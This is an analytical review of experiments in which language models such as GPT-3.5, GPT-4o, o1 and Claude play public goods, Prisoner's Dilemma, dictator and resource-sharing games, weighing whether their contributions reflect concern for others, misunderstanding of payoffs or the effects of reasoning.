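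Other researchers found similar generosity. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, a review by Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65.4% of the time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37% for people. Because there was no later round, cooperating couldn't encourage the other player to cooperate in return. The same model gave more than people did in the dictator game and never kept everything. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) covers the trust game, in which one player sends money to a second, who decides how much to send back. Three language models returned between 23% and 32%, while people returned 17%.

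The dictator game probably provides the strongest argument that concern for others explains the contributions. Unlike a player in the public goods game, the dictator does not have to divide R by N to work out the return on what it gives. It loses exactly that amount, so misunderstanding the return is not a plausible reason for giving half.

However, a preference for the middle number could also produce an equal split. In GAMA-Bench's number-guessing game, where the winning number is two thirds of the average guess, GPT-3.5 agents started by guessing about 50 out of 100, which is a poor guess. In another game, where players want to visit a bar only if it isn't too full, GPT-3.5 went about half the time regardless of the bar's capacity. Mei and colleagues gave their models a game in which a player opens some of 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings. Both models mostly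 opened 50, which maximises the expected payoff but is also the middle number. This preference can't explain GPT-4's 91.7% cooperation, but it makes GPT-3.5's generosity harder to interpret.

### An estimated weight of 1

Mei and colleagues also estimated how much weight the models gave to other players' payoffs. They assumed that a player maximises b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff, which makes the weight on others w = (1 − b)/b. For each b, they calculated the best result the player could have expected against the human participants and how far its actual choices fell short. The average squared shortfall was smallest at b = 0.5 for both models and b = 0.6 for people. The models therefore weighted a partner's payoff as much as their own (w = 1), while people weighted it about two thirds as much (w ≈ 0.67).

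A weight of 1 is above the break-even weight in every social dilemma, so this estimate, if accurate, would explain the contributions. But the method favours b = 0.5 in some of the games. In the dictator game, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so a player with equal weights is indifferent between all splits, and any choice, even a random one, counts as a perfect fit at b = 0.5. The same is true of the second player in the trust game. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this indifference, and they fitted a second function that favours even splits. In the ultimatum game, where a player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, the best fit was complete selfishness.

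The public goods results fit the estimate only roughly. Contributing breaks even at a weight of one third, so a weight of 1 implies contributing everything. But GPT-4 earned more for itself than GPT-3.5 did against the same human opponents, so it must have contributed less and kept some of its money on average. The human estimate of two thirds also implies full contributions, but people gave even less than GPT-4.

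The generosity was also unstable. As the dictator, GPT-3.5 gave significantly more when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its decision or told it that a game host was watching. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 mostly accepted $1 out of $100 when they asked it to play as a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 as a legislator. People are sensitive to such things too, but a weight that depends on the role in the prompt can't be carried over from one experiment to another, least of all to GAMA-Bench, where the prompt assigned a selfish goal.

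In contrast, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, found that GPT-4 cooperated significantly less often than people in a Prisoner's Dilemma and came close to the selfish equilibrium. Each player could keep a sum of money or give it up so that the other player received double, so giving was worthwhile for anyone who put a weight above 0.5 on the other's payoff. One difference is that Polachek and colleagues used single-round games, while Mei and colleagues used five rounds, in which a selfish player may cooperate early to keep the other cooperating. In the five-round games, GPT-4 played as if cooperation had to be mutual, since every session that had cooperated switched to defection after the other player defected. Some of its apparent concern may therefore have been calculation.

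Later models differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 39.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both made by Anthropic. The generosity of early chatbots is therefore not a general property of language models. The larger Claude models cooperated more, the opposite of the pattern within model families in GAMA-Bench, so one can't assume that cooperation disappears as models become more capable.

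### What the winners of a mixed game contributed

In *Beyond Static Datasets*, Li, Li and Liu (2023) ran one of the first public goods games with different language models in the same group. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM played ten games in which they learned only their own earnings after each round, and ten in which they saw an ordered list of everyone's contributions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 earned more than PaLM and GPT-3.5 in both versions, with GPT-4 earning the most in the first and Claude 2 in the second.

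Li and colleagues published earnings but not contributions, though one can work out the order of contributions from the earnings. All members of a group receive the same share of the pot, so if one player ends with 30 tokens more than another, it contributed 30 fewer. GPT-4 and Claude 2 earned more than the other two, so they must have contributed less.

The researchers saw this as better decision-making, which is reasonable if the aim is to earn more than the others, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 and Claude 2 cared less. Li and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example in which contributions are multiplied by 1.2 and divided by four. If the experiment used those values, the break-even weight was 0.78, so a player who valued others' money at 70% of its own would still have had reason to keep everything. Lu and colleagues mention another early experiment in which GPT-4 won most often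 against models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 but didn't get the highest reward. A player can beat everyone in its group by giving the least and still earn little if the others also give little.

### The argument from the instruction

The case for misunderstanding starts from the prompt. Huang and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own tokens, and chat models generally try to follow prompts. A player who tries to maximise its own tokens and understands the payoffs keeps everything in the final round, if not earlier. GPT-3.5 gave away about 60% of its tokens, so if it was trying to follow the instruction, it must have misjudged the effect of contributing.

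The weak premise is that the model was trying to follow the instruction. Developers usually train chat models to be benevolent, as Lu and colleagues point out, and this training might make a model give some weight to other players' interests despite what the prompt says. Similarly, a person whose boss says "make as much money as you can" may still refuse to cheat customers. This could also explain why telling GPT-3.5 to be selfish and greedy didn't reduce its contributions, although that instruction would also have no effect on a model that ignores the payoffs.

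This defence fails at R = 0, where GPT-3.5 still gave 58% although no weight on others, however large, would justify giving. The model may value giving for its own sake, but that is not concern for what happens to others, and a player with that preference doesn't need to understand the game to contribute.

GPT-3.5 also had trouble with payoffs in another study. In *Reproducing the “Flip a Coin or Vote” experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hutschemaekers (2024) had the two models stand in for people in an experiment by Hoffmann and Renes. Groups of three decide whether to carry out a public project. Each player has a private valuation, which may be negative, and receives that amount if the project goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. Before deciding on the project, players choose between two decision procedures, such as a majority vote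 or a coin flip.

GPT-3.5 struggled to calculate its payoffs and to interpret positive and negative valuations. A player who makes these mistakes may support a project that loses it money, which might look like concern for others if only the choice is observed. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step increased its rational choices by 22%. GPT-4o appeared to understand the rules, and in the first part of the experiment its share of rational choices was at least as high as that of people.

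The experiment involves different arithmetic from a public goods game, and Hutschemaekers found GPT-3.5 weakest when it had to choose a procedure, which is arguably the harder task. So this only makes a misunderstanding in GAMA-Bench more plausible. The Prisoner's Dilemma study gives some support from a simpler game. In early trials, Polachek and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't correctly identify the payoffs that followed from the written rules, so they added a table of payoffs to the prompt. (They note that the human study they were replicating doesn't report whether its participants had identified the payoffs either.)

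Even with the table, the order of the questions had a clearer effect than the size of the stake. Polachek and colleagues asked about stakes of 100, 200 and 400 yen in different orders. All three models cooperated most in the first game they saw and least in the last, whichever stake came first. Neither a stable concern for others nor a correct calculation would produce this order effect.

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* varied the density of the networks in which GPT-3.5 played with its neighbours, and the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition. A player concerned for others should cooperate more as the benefit to them grows, so this result favours misunderstanding or a fixed habit as the explanation.

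### Mistaking the multiplier for one's own return

Misunderstanding is hard to test as an explanation unless the mistake is specified, because different mistakes lead to different behaviour. A player who ignores the payoffs and picks a number at random would contribute about 50% on average at every R. Another player could read in the prompt that the experimenter multiplies the pot by 2 and conclude that each token they contribute comes back to them as two, forgetting that all ten players share the result.

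A selfish player with this belief thinks the private return is +100% when it is −80%. It contributes everything, which looks like generosity, but it may well explain that contributing is profitable. Describing the game as having a "return" of 2 makes the mistake even easier.

The table shows what three kinds of player would do in a ten-player game. The first two understand the payoffs, and the third mistakes R for its own return.

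| R | Break-even weight | Selfish player | Player with w = 0.6 | Selfish player who takes R for its own return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none suffices | keeps all | keeps all | keeps all |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | keeps all | keeps all | keeps all |
| 1 | 1 | keeps all | keeps all | indifferent |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | keeps all | keeps all | gives all |
| 2 | 0.44 | keeps all | gives all | gives all |
| 4 | 0.17 | keeps all | gives all | gives all |
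| 15 | below 0 | gives all | gives all | gives all |

The mistaken player and the one with w = 0.6 differ only at R = 1 and R = 1.5. A player with w = 1, the weight that Mei and colleagues estimated for their chatbots, would match the mistaken player in every row. Both compare R with 1, the mistaken player because it thinks it will receive R tokens itself, and the player with w = 1 because the group will receive them. An experimenter could not distinguish these two by changing R or N, and would have to ask the player what it expects to earn.

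GPT-3.5 in GAMA-Bench fits none of these columns, because the players in all three keep everything at R = 0 and R = 0.5, and GPT-3.5 does not. If it misunderstood the game, it probably made a more basic mistake than confusing the two returns.

### Playing the game from memory

A model may also recognise the game and repeat what players usually do in it, without weighing anyone's payoffs. Economists have published a lot about public goods games, and language models learn from large amounts of published text. Huang and colleagues varied the parameters of their games to check for this kind of memorisation.

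There is a hint of this in the number-guessing game. Huang and colleagues changed the fraction that determines the winning number, and GPT-3.5's average choice was 34.59 for both one half and two thirds. People in an earlier experiment averaged 27.05 for one half and 36.73 for two thirds. The model's average for one half is closer to the human average for two thirds, the usual version of the game, than to the human average for one half. The model wasn't simply repeating one number, though, because it averaged 74.92 when the fraction was four thirds.

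A model could have picked up two patterns for public goods games. In reports of experiments, people give 40% to 60% in a single round, while textbooks state that the rational contribution is zero. Whatever the value of R, a model would give about half if it copied the people and nothing if it copied the textbooks. Copying the textbooks could explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's zero contributions.

GPT-3.5's average contribution of 61% is near the human range, but its contributions increased over the rounds, while human contributions usually fall. Copying people could explain the average, but not the departure from the best-known trend in human play. A general habit of cooperating when a prompt mentions contributions to a public good seems at least as likely an explanation as copying.

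### Returns below 1 and above N

Contributions between R = 1 and R = N are hard to interpret because they have many possible causes. At R = 2, a contribution of 60% could come from concern that varies from choice to choice, misreading the return, guessing or memory. Testing several values in this range does not fully separate these causes. Contributions that rise with R would fit concern, because the break-even weight falls as R increases. They would also fit a selfish player who makes more mistakes when the loss from each is smaller, since the loss per token falls from 80% at R = 2 to 60% at R = 4. Many studies nevertheless stay inside the range. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses factors of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which all lie inside it if there are at least three players.

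When R is below 1, only someone who values others' tokens above their own would contribute, so contributions there are a fairly direct measure of error or habit. R = 0 is the clearest test, but a pot that always vanishes may confuse a model that understands the normal game. A factor of 0.8 looks like an ordinary rule, and with ten players, a contributor would still have to value others' tokens at 1.28 times their own.

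When R is greater than N, even a selfish player earns more by contributing, so keeping any tokens suggests error, habit or spite. A remembered rule to free-ride also gives the wrong answer in this range, so a model that contributes nothing at both R = 2 and R = 15 has probably not calculated either choice.

Experimenters need to test values of R both below 1 and above N to tell what kind of error a model is making. A model that guesses at random gives about half its endowment in both cases. A model biased toward contributing gives a lot in both cases, so its contributions at R = 15 alone can't distinguish it from a model that has fully understood the game.

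### Mixtures

More than one explanation may apply to the same model. For example, a model might guess in 60% of its choices, contributing half its endowment on average, and make the other 40% with full understanding and a weight of 0.6. It would then contribute an average of 30% of its endowment at R = 0, 70% at R = 2 and 70% at R = 15. If the choices made with full understanding were selfish instead, it would contribute 30%, 30% and 70%.

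In this simple model, the rise in contributions between R = 0 and R = 2 measures the part due to concern for others, and the rise between R = 2 and R = 15 measures the part due to informed selfishness. The calculation assumes guessing is the same at every return. It would also attribute concern to a language model that mistakes R for its own return.

For GPT-3.5, the first rise was from 58.0% to 58.7%, which leaves almost nothing for concern for others to explain. But with only one run at each return, the margin of error on the difference is more than 20 points, so a modest amount of concern could have gone undetected. Twenty runs at each return would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

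## Do models that reason more free-ride more?

If GPT-3.5 contributed because it hadn't worked out the payoffs, a model that does work them out should contribute less, at least if it plays to earn tokens for itself. Researchers have since tested this with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Most of these models do contribute less, and researchers usually infer that they understand the game and free-ride deliberately. GAMA-Bench had already found hints of this. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-3.5's contributions from 59% to 44%, and the more capable models mostly contributed the least.

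Reasoning could also lower contributions by making a model give less weight to the other players' payoffs, predict lower contributions from them, or draw on textbooks in which rational players contribute nothing.

### GPT-4o with time to think

The most direct test varies only how much a single model reasons. Li and Shirado (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. GPT-4o played in a group of four in which each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none. The experimenter doubled the pot and split it equally, so the private return was −50% and the break-even weight was one third. The game lasted one round, but the prompt left open whether more would follow.

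The prompt described the two options and stated no goal. It added only that everything else, including "preferable strategies," was uncertain.

Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When they asked it to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. In another condition, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This lowered contributions by 57.7%, to roughly 40%.

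GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 96%, so it had almost no room to rise, and any disruption would lower it. If the extra steps had only made the model choose at random, it would have contributed about half the time. With 15 steps, its rate was more than three standard errors below half, so the steps did push it towards keeping its points. The evidence from reflection is weaker, because 40% is only about two standard errors below half, and a request to think again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Contributing was also always "Option A" and keeping always "Option B," and Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

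In one example, a five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, went through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, and compared them. In the last step, it accounted for uncertainty and for "maximizing self-interest," although the prompt hadn't mentioned self-interest. In this trial, GPT-4o added a selfish goal as well as comparing the outcomes, so a better understanding of the payoffs may be only part of the reason for the drop in cooperation.

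### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five developers, again running 100 trials of each game with each model. The table shows how often each model contributed or cooperated, and what share of its points it gave away in the dictator game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
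| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

All five reasoning models contributed less in the public goods game than their non-reasoning counterparts, and each difference was statistically significant. The Claude and Qwen rows best isolate the effect of reasoning because each compares two modes of the same model. GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in training in ways OpenAI hasn't published.

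Claude with extended thinking still contributed in 93% of trials, so reasoning about the game doesn't by itself make a model free-ride. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, cooperated in only 3% of its Prisoner's Dilemmas, so models can also defect without reasoning.

Reasoning did more than correct mistakes about the return from the multiplied pot, because gifts in the dictator game fell in all five pairs. As the previous section noted, such mistakes are not a plausible reason for those gifts.

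The fall was small for o1. It gave nothing in 16% of trials and 42% on average, so it gave about half in the other trials. It split its points with a partner even though it lost every point it gave, yet it refused to contribute in 80% of public goods games, where it lost only half a point for each point given. A fixed weight on others' points can't explain both choices, because a player who gives points away one for one must value the partner's points at least as much as its own, and would then always contribute in the public goods game.

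A preference for equal outcomes fits better. Dictators can equalise the outcome on their own. In the public goods game everyone starts equal, and a sole contributor ends with 50 points while the other three have 150 each. A model that dislikes inequality and expects the others to keep their points therefore has a reason to keep its own. Reasoning could lower contributions in this way by making a model think about what the others will do, without making it any greedier. (A habit of splitting things in half would also fit o1's gifts.)

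Results from the punishment games are also evidence against pure greed. In one game, a player can pay 6 points to take 30 from someone who has stolen from a third person. DeepSeek-R1, which never contributed in the public goods game, paid to punish in all 100 trials. Other reasoning models punished less often than their counterparts. For example, o1 punished in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado found no consistent effect of reasoning on punishment across the five families.

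### Groups with both kinds of model

In their last experiment, Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play ten rounds, using every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures seem to be the group's total gain beyond its endowments. Each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the group's total, so four agents can gain at most 4,000 over ten rounds. The earnings correspond to contribution rates of about 98% and 19%.

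Groups with more o1 agents earned less, and within mixed groups o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o, especially in the early rounds. Both results follow from who contributed and the payoff formula, so they add little to the evidence on contributions.

GPT-4o contributed less when it played with o1, and its contributions fell faster the more o1 agents were in the group. The o1 agents contributed slightly more when they played with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each model, the overall contribution rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. At least some of GPT-4o's contributions therefore depended on what the others contributed, and a few free-riders could undo them.

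### A choice between two kinds of group

The other main source of the claim that reasoning leads to free-riding is an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. They adapted a study by Gürerk and others in which people chose between groups with and without punishment. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose one of the two groups and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it among the group's members.

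In the sanctioning group, members then saw one another's contributions and could spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Members kept whatever they didn't spend. The other group had no sanctions, and its members kept the 20 extra tokens. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

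Because the pot is shared only within a group, an agent's private return on a contribution depends on the group's size. With all seven agents in one group, the private return is −77% and the break-even weight is 0.56. With two members, the private return is −20%. An agent alone in a group gains 60% on each token it contributes.

In a full group with sanctions, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains about 15.4, but then loses 18 if each of the six others spends one token on punishing it. A purely selfish agent that expects this punishment should contribute, so high contributions in the sanctioning group don't necessarily show generosity.

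| Model | Average contribution | Rounds in the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 63% | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 46% | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 46% | 47.6% | 51.4% |
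| o1-mini | 27% | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The four models without built-in reasoning contributed 77% of their tokens on average, and the five reasoning configurations contributed 48%. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 of 20 tokens, or about 92%, and only Llama matched them. Most rows are averages of five runs, but those for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from one run each because the models were expensive.

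Although the reasoning models contributed less as a group, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort went up, from 46% to 55% to 63%. Comparing settings of a single model tests the effect of reasoning more directly than comparing o1-mini with Llama. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if more reasoning led to more free-riding. However, the high-effort run also included many more contributions near zero, balanced by many near the maximum, and a single run can't settle the question.

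Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns over time. The four ordinary models contributed more as the rounds went on, while o1-mini's contributions collapsed towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini barely changed and mostly gave about half its tokens. At high effort, o3-mini switched back and forth between cooperation and free-riding, as did o1-preview.

Only o1-mini settled into free-riding. Steadily giving 10 of 20 tokens maximises neither the agent's earnings nor the group's. It looks more like the preference for the middle number that the previous section described in older models.

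At high effort, o3-mini also earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, averaging 37 tokens per round, so its reasoning did not lead it to the highest payoff. Its contributions should have brought it to about 47.5 tokens. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so the shortfall implies that each agent spent about 2.6 tokens per round on punishment.

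To check whether the results depended on the chosen numbers, the researchers also ran Llama and o1-mini once each with multipliers of 1.2 and 2.5. Llama contributed about 94% with both. o1-mini contributed 20% at 1.2 and 7% at 2.5, even though a higher multiplier makes contributions more valuable to the group. With only one run at each value, the difference could be chance.

### What the models gave as reasons

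The agents had to explain each decision, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the explanations into 15 categories. Arguments for cooperation appeared in 91.5% of the increasingly cooperative models' explanations of how much they contributed, compared with 28.1% of o1-mini's. Equilibrium play came up in 35.9% of o1-mini's explanations and free-riding in 28.3%, but both were rare in the cooperative models' explanations.

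The explanations of one o1-mini agent show how it came to free-ride. In the first round, it joined the sanctioning group and gave 10 tokens to balance its own gain with the group's. Other members punished it, and it recorded a payoff of about −10.7 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions and gave nothing, explaining that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff."

That statement is correct for a group with several members and no sanctions. But the agent reached it after a bad first round, so its free-riding was a reaction to that round as well as a result of calculation. The timing also doesn't fit an agent that recites a textbook from the start, even though the prompt told every agent that it was playing a public goods game.

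Llama's explanations sound concerned for the group, but they also mention its own earnings. In round 6, it gave all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff." In a full group, each of those tokens returned only 0.23 to Llama. This resembles the error described in the previous section, in which a selfish player mistakes the group's return for its own. Overall, the cooperative models mentioned maximising payoffs in 84.5% of their explanations.

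Llama also predicted that a large contribution might earn it rewards, which is reasonable in this game. We would need to see the same model play without sanctions to know how much of its giving came from the mistake.

Reasoning models make mistakes too. In round 14, o1-preview correctly calculated that it would gain by contributing if it were alone in the sanctioning group. It then wrote that contributing everything was best whatever the others did, which is false if even one other agent joins. In the next round, its reasoning supported contributing 20 tokens, but it contributed 10.

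That mismatch is also a reason to treat the explanations with caution. The researchers classified a short justification in each answer, which may differ from the longer reasoning that o1 and o3 models carry out before they answer. The ordinary models also wrote down their reasons before choosing a number. GPT-4o did so here and never contributed less than a quarter of its endowment, although written reasoning had sharply cut its contributions in Li and Shirado's game.

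### The same model under different instructions

Neither experiment told the models to earn as much as possible, whereas the GAMA-Bench prompt ordered them to be selfish. But the agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game saw their cumulative payoff and their rank in each past round, and the prompt for choosing a group asked them to reason deeply about "the best strategy." A model could easily conclude from this that it should try to come out ahead.

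Many later experiments do tell models to maximise their own payoff. The public goods prompt in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tells each model that its goal is to maximise its final payout. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise instructs each model to maximise its own points.

GPT-4o has played under enough different conditions to show how much they matter.

| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Reasons before choosing | Private return | GPT-4o's contributions |
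|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | maximise own tokens | no | −80% | 9% |
| Li and Shirado | none | no | −50% | 96% |
| Li and Shirado, 15 steps | none | yes | −50% | 33% |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | none | yes | −77% in a full group, before sanctions | 69% |
| Tewolde and colleagues | maximise own points | yes | −50% | about 20% |

GPT-4o contributed very little in GAMA-Bench even when it wasn't asked to reason step by step. An instruction to collect tokens may therefore be enough to make a capable model free-ride, although the lower return could also be a cause. Written reasoning had a large effect in the one comparison that changed little else. GPT-4o still gave over two thirds of its tokens when it reasoned in a game with sanctions and no selfish goal.

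GPT-4o's 96% is therefore poor evidence that it misunderstood the game. Contributing isn't a mistake when the model is given no goal, and a model that values the other players' points more than a third as much as its own should contribute. GPT-4o may adopt a different goal when it reasons step by step.

### Why stronger models do better in a shared fishery

In GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), more capable models cooperated more. Its agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and decide each month how much to take. Of the fifteen language models tested, all but the most powerful used up the resource, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents made the resource last longer (correlation 0.83).

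In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each group has five copies of the same model and plays for twelve months. Under the rules in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next month, up to that limit. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units.

With those numbers, five agents can take 10 units each, leave 50, and find 100 again a month later. An agent that does this for a year collects 120 units. If it instead takes everything the others leave in the first month, it gets 60 units and then nothing for the remaining eleven months, because the lake is empty. A selfish agent therefore does far better by showing restraint when the others do, at least until the game is nearly over.

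In a public goods game with ten players and R = 2, a contributed token returns 0.2 tokens to the contributor, and this return never grows. The contributor therefore loses by contributing, unless others' future contributions depend on its own. A fish left in the lake, by contrast, can become two after a month, four after two months and eight after three, as long as the lake isn't full and nobody takes the increase. If five agents split the eight fish equally, each gets 1.6. An agent that leaves a fish can therefore end up with more than it gave up, although the other agents may take the fish first.

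An agent that pursues its own payoff and calculates well will therefore keep its tokens in a public goods game but leave fish in the lake in GovSim. *Theory of Scene* describes a version of GovSim in which the agents are told to maximise their long-run harvest. An agent that ignores the consequences of its choice may give away too much in a public goods game but take too many fish in GovSim.

So GovSim is consistent with the public goods results, and it doesn't show that stronger models care more about others. Its agents could also talk to one another between months, which helps groups reach agreements. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that better reasoning makes models uncooperative in general.

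### Models from 2025 and 2026

Tewolde and colleagues tested more recent models in a single-round game with three players and R = 1.5. The private return was again −50%, and the break-even weight was one half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always free-rode. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, free-rode about 80% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash free-rode both when it could reason and when it had to return only a decision. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also free-rode. Earlier experiments found a gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, but here both kinds kept their points. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so even a direct answer may reflect reasoning learned in training. The instruction to maximise points is a simpler explanation, and the experiment can't rule it out.

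Other results also weaken the link between free-riding and reasoning at the moment of choice. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), neither GPT-4o nor the reasoning model o1-preview cooperated until they could send each other messages. *The Memory Curse* (2026) covers four social dilemmas with explicit reasoning switched off. In one of them, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time when it saw no history and 25% when it saw 80 past rounds, while Gemma 3 12B almost always cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it.

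There is better evidence that the newest reasoning models understand the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules so that cooperating could be in a player's own interest. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In others, they could hand their decision to a mediator or agree on payments that depended on what each player did. Averaged over four dilemmas, players without these arrangements achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Repetition raised this to 59%, mediators to 70% and payment contracts to 80%.

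A model that always repeats the textbook's advice to contribute nothing wouldn't respond in this way. Most of the models' explanations referred to their own payoff, and misunderstanding of the rules almost never came up. (GPT-4o was sometimes an exception of another kind. It recognised which action was best for it and then picked at random to stay unpredictable.)

In the harmony game, each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does, as in a public goods game with R above N. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all cooperated 100% of the time in this game, with one run per model and condition. The older non-reasoning models did not show the same understanding. The reasoning models didn't always cooperate in the study's social dilemma, so their perfect record in the harmony game probably reflects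 its payoffs.

Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may be greedy because reasoning techniques grew out of competitive games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and the models carry this outlook into games where everyone can gain. A player with that outlook would also withhold cooperation in the harmony game if doing so hurt the others more than itself, but the models didn't. Other reasoning models may still misjudge cooperative tasks. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 argued for defection in 39.3% of its private thoughts, although it lost nothing by helping.

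Not all recent models free-ride when they play several rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports complete public goods results for eleven models. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less.

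## Do contributions follow the return?

A model that takes the payoffs into account should react when they change. The simplest way to check this in a public goods game is to vary only R. GPT-3.5 failed this test, contributing as much when the pot paid nothing as when it doubled. Similar tests of more recent models have had mixed results.

A model can pass the test without changing its contributions, because a purely selfish player should contribute nothing whenever R is below N. Contributing the same amount, well above zero, even as R falls to 0 fits neither selfishness nor concern for others.

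The table collects experiments that varied the return within one design. The ten-player rows come from Huang and colleagues, and the seven-player rows from the game with optional sanctions by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, with returns for a group that all seven agents have joined. The three-player rows come from *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* and the four-player rows from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The columns marked "calc." follow from N and R by arithmetic. (The four-player study gives the MPCR, so there R is the calculated figure.)

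| N | R | MPCR (calc.) | Private return (calc.) | Group return (calc.) | Break-even weight (calc.) | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −100% | −100% | none suffices | GPT-3.5 58.0%, LLaMA 3.1 70B 4.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −95% | −50% | 2.11 | GPT-3.5 71.0%, LLaMA 4.5%, Gemini 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | −90% | 0% | 1 | GPT-3.5 47.5%, LLaMA 4.7%, Gemini 0% |
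| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | −80% | +100% | 0.44 | GPT-3.5 58.7%, LLaMA 6.6%, Gemini 0% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | −60% | +300% | 0.17 | GPT-3.5 74.1%, LLaMA 17.1%, Gemini 0% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.17 | −83% | +20% | 0.81 | Llama 3.3 70B about 94%, o1-mini 20% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | −77% | +60% | 0.56 | Llama 3.3 70B 94%, o1-mini 27% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.36 | −64% | +150% | 0.30 | Llama 3.3 70B about 94%, o1-mini 7% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.37 | −63% | +10% | 0.86 | lowest of the three (plotted only) |
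| 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | −33% | +100% | 0.25 | in between (plotted only) |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.97 | −3% | +190% | 0.02 | highest of the three (plotted only) |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.30 | −70% | +20% | 0.78 | pooled with other games |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | −50% | +100% | 0.33 | pooled with other games |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 | −20% | +220% | 0.08 | pooled with other games |

### LLaMA's 5%

Huang and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, at the same five values of R as GPT-3.5. LLaMA contributed just under 5% at R = 0, 0.5 and 1, where giving doesn't increase the group's total. Its contributions rose to 6.6% at R = 2 and 17.1% at R = 4.

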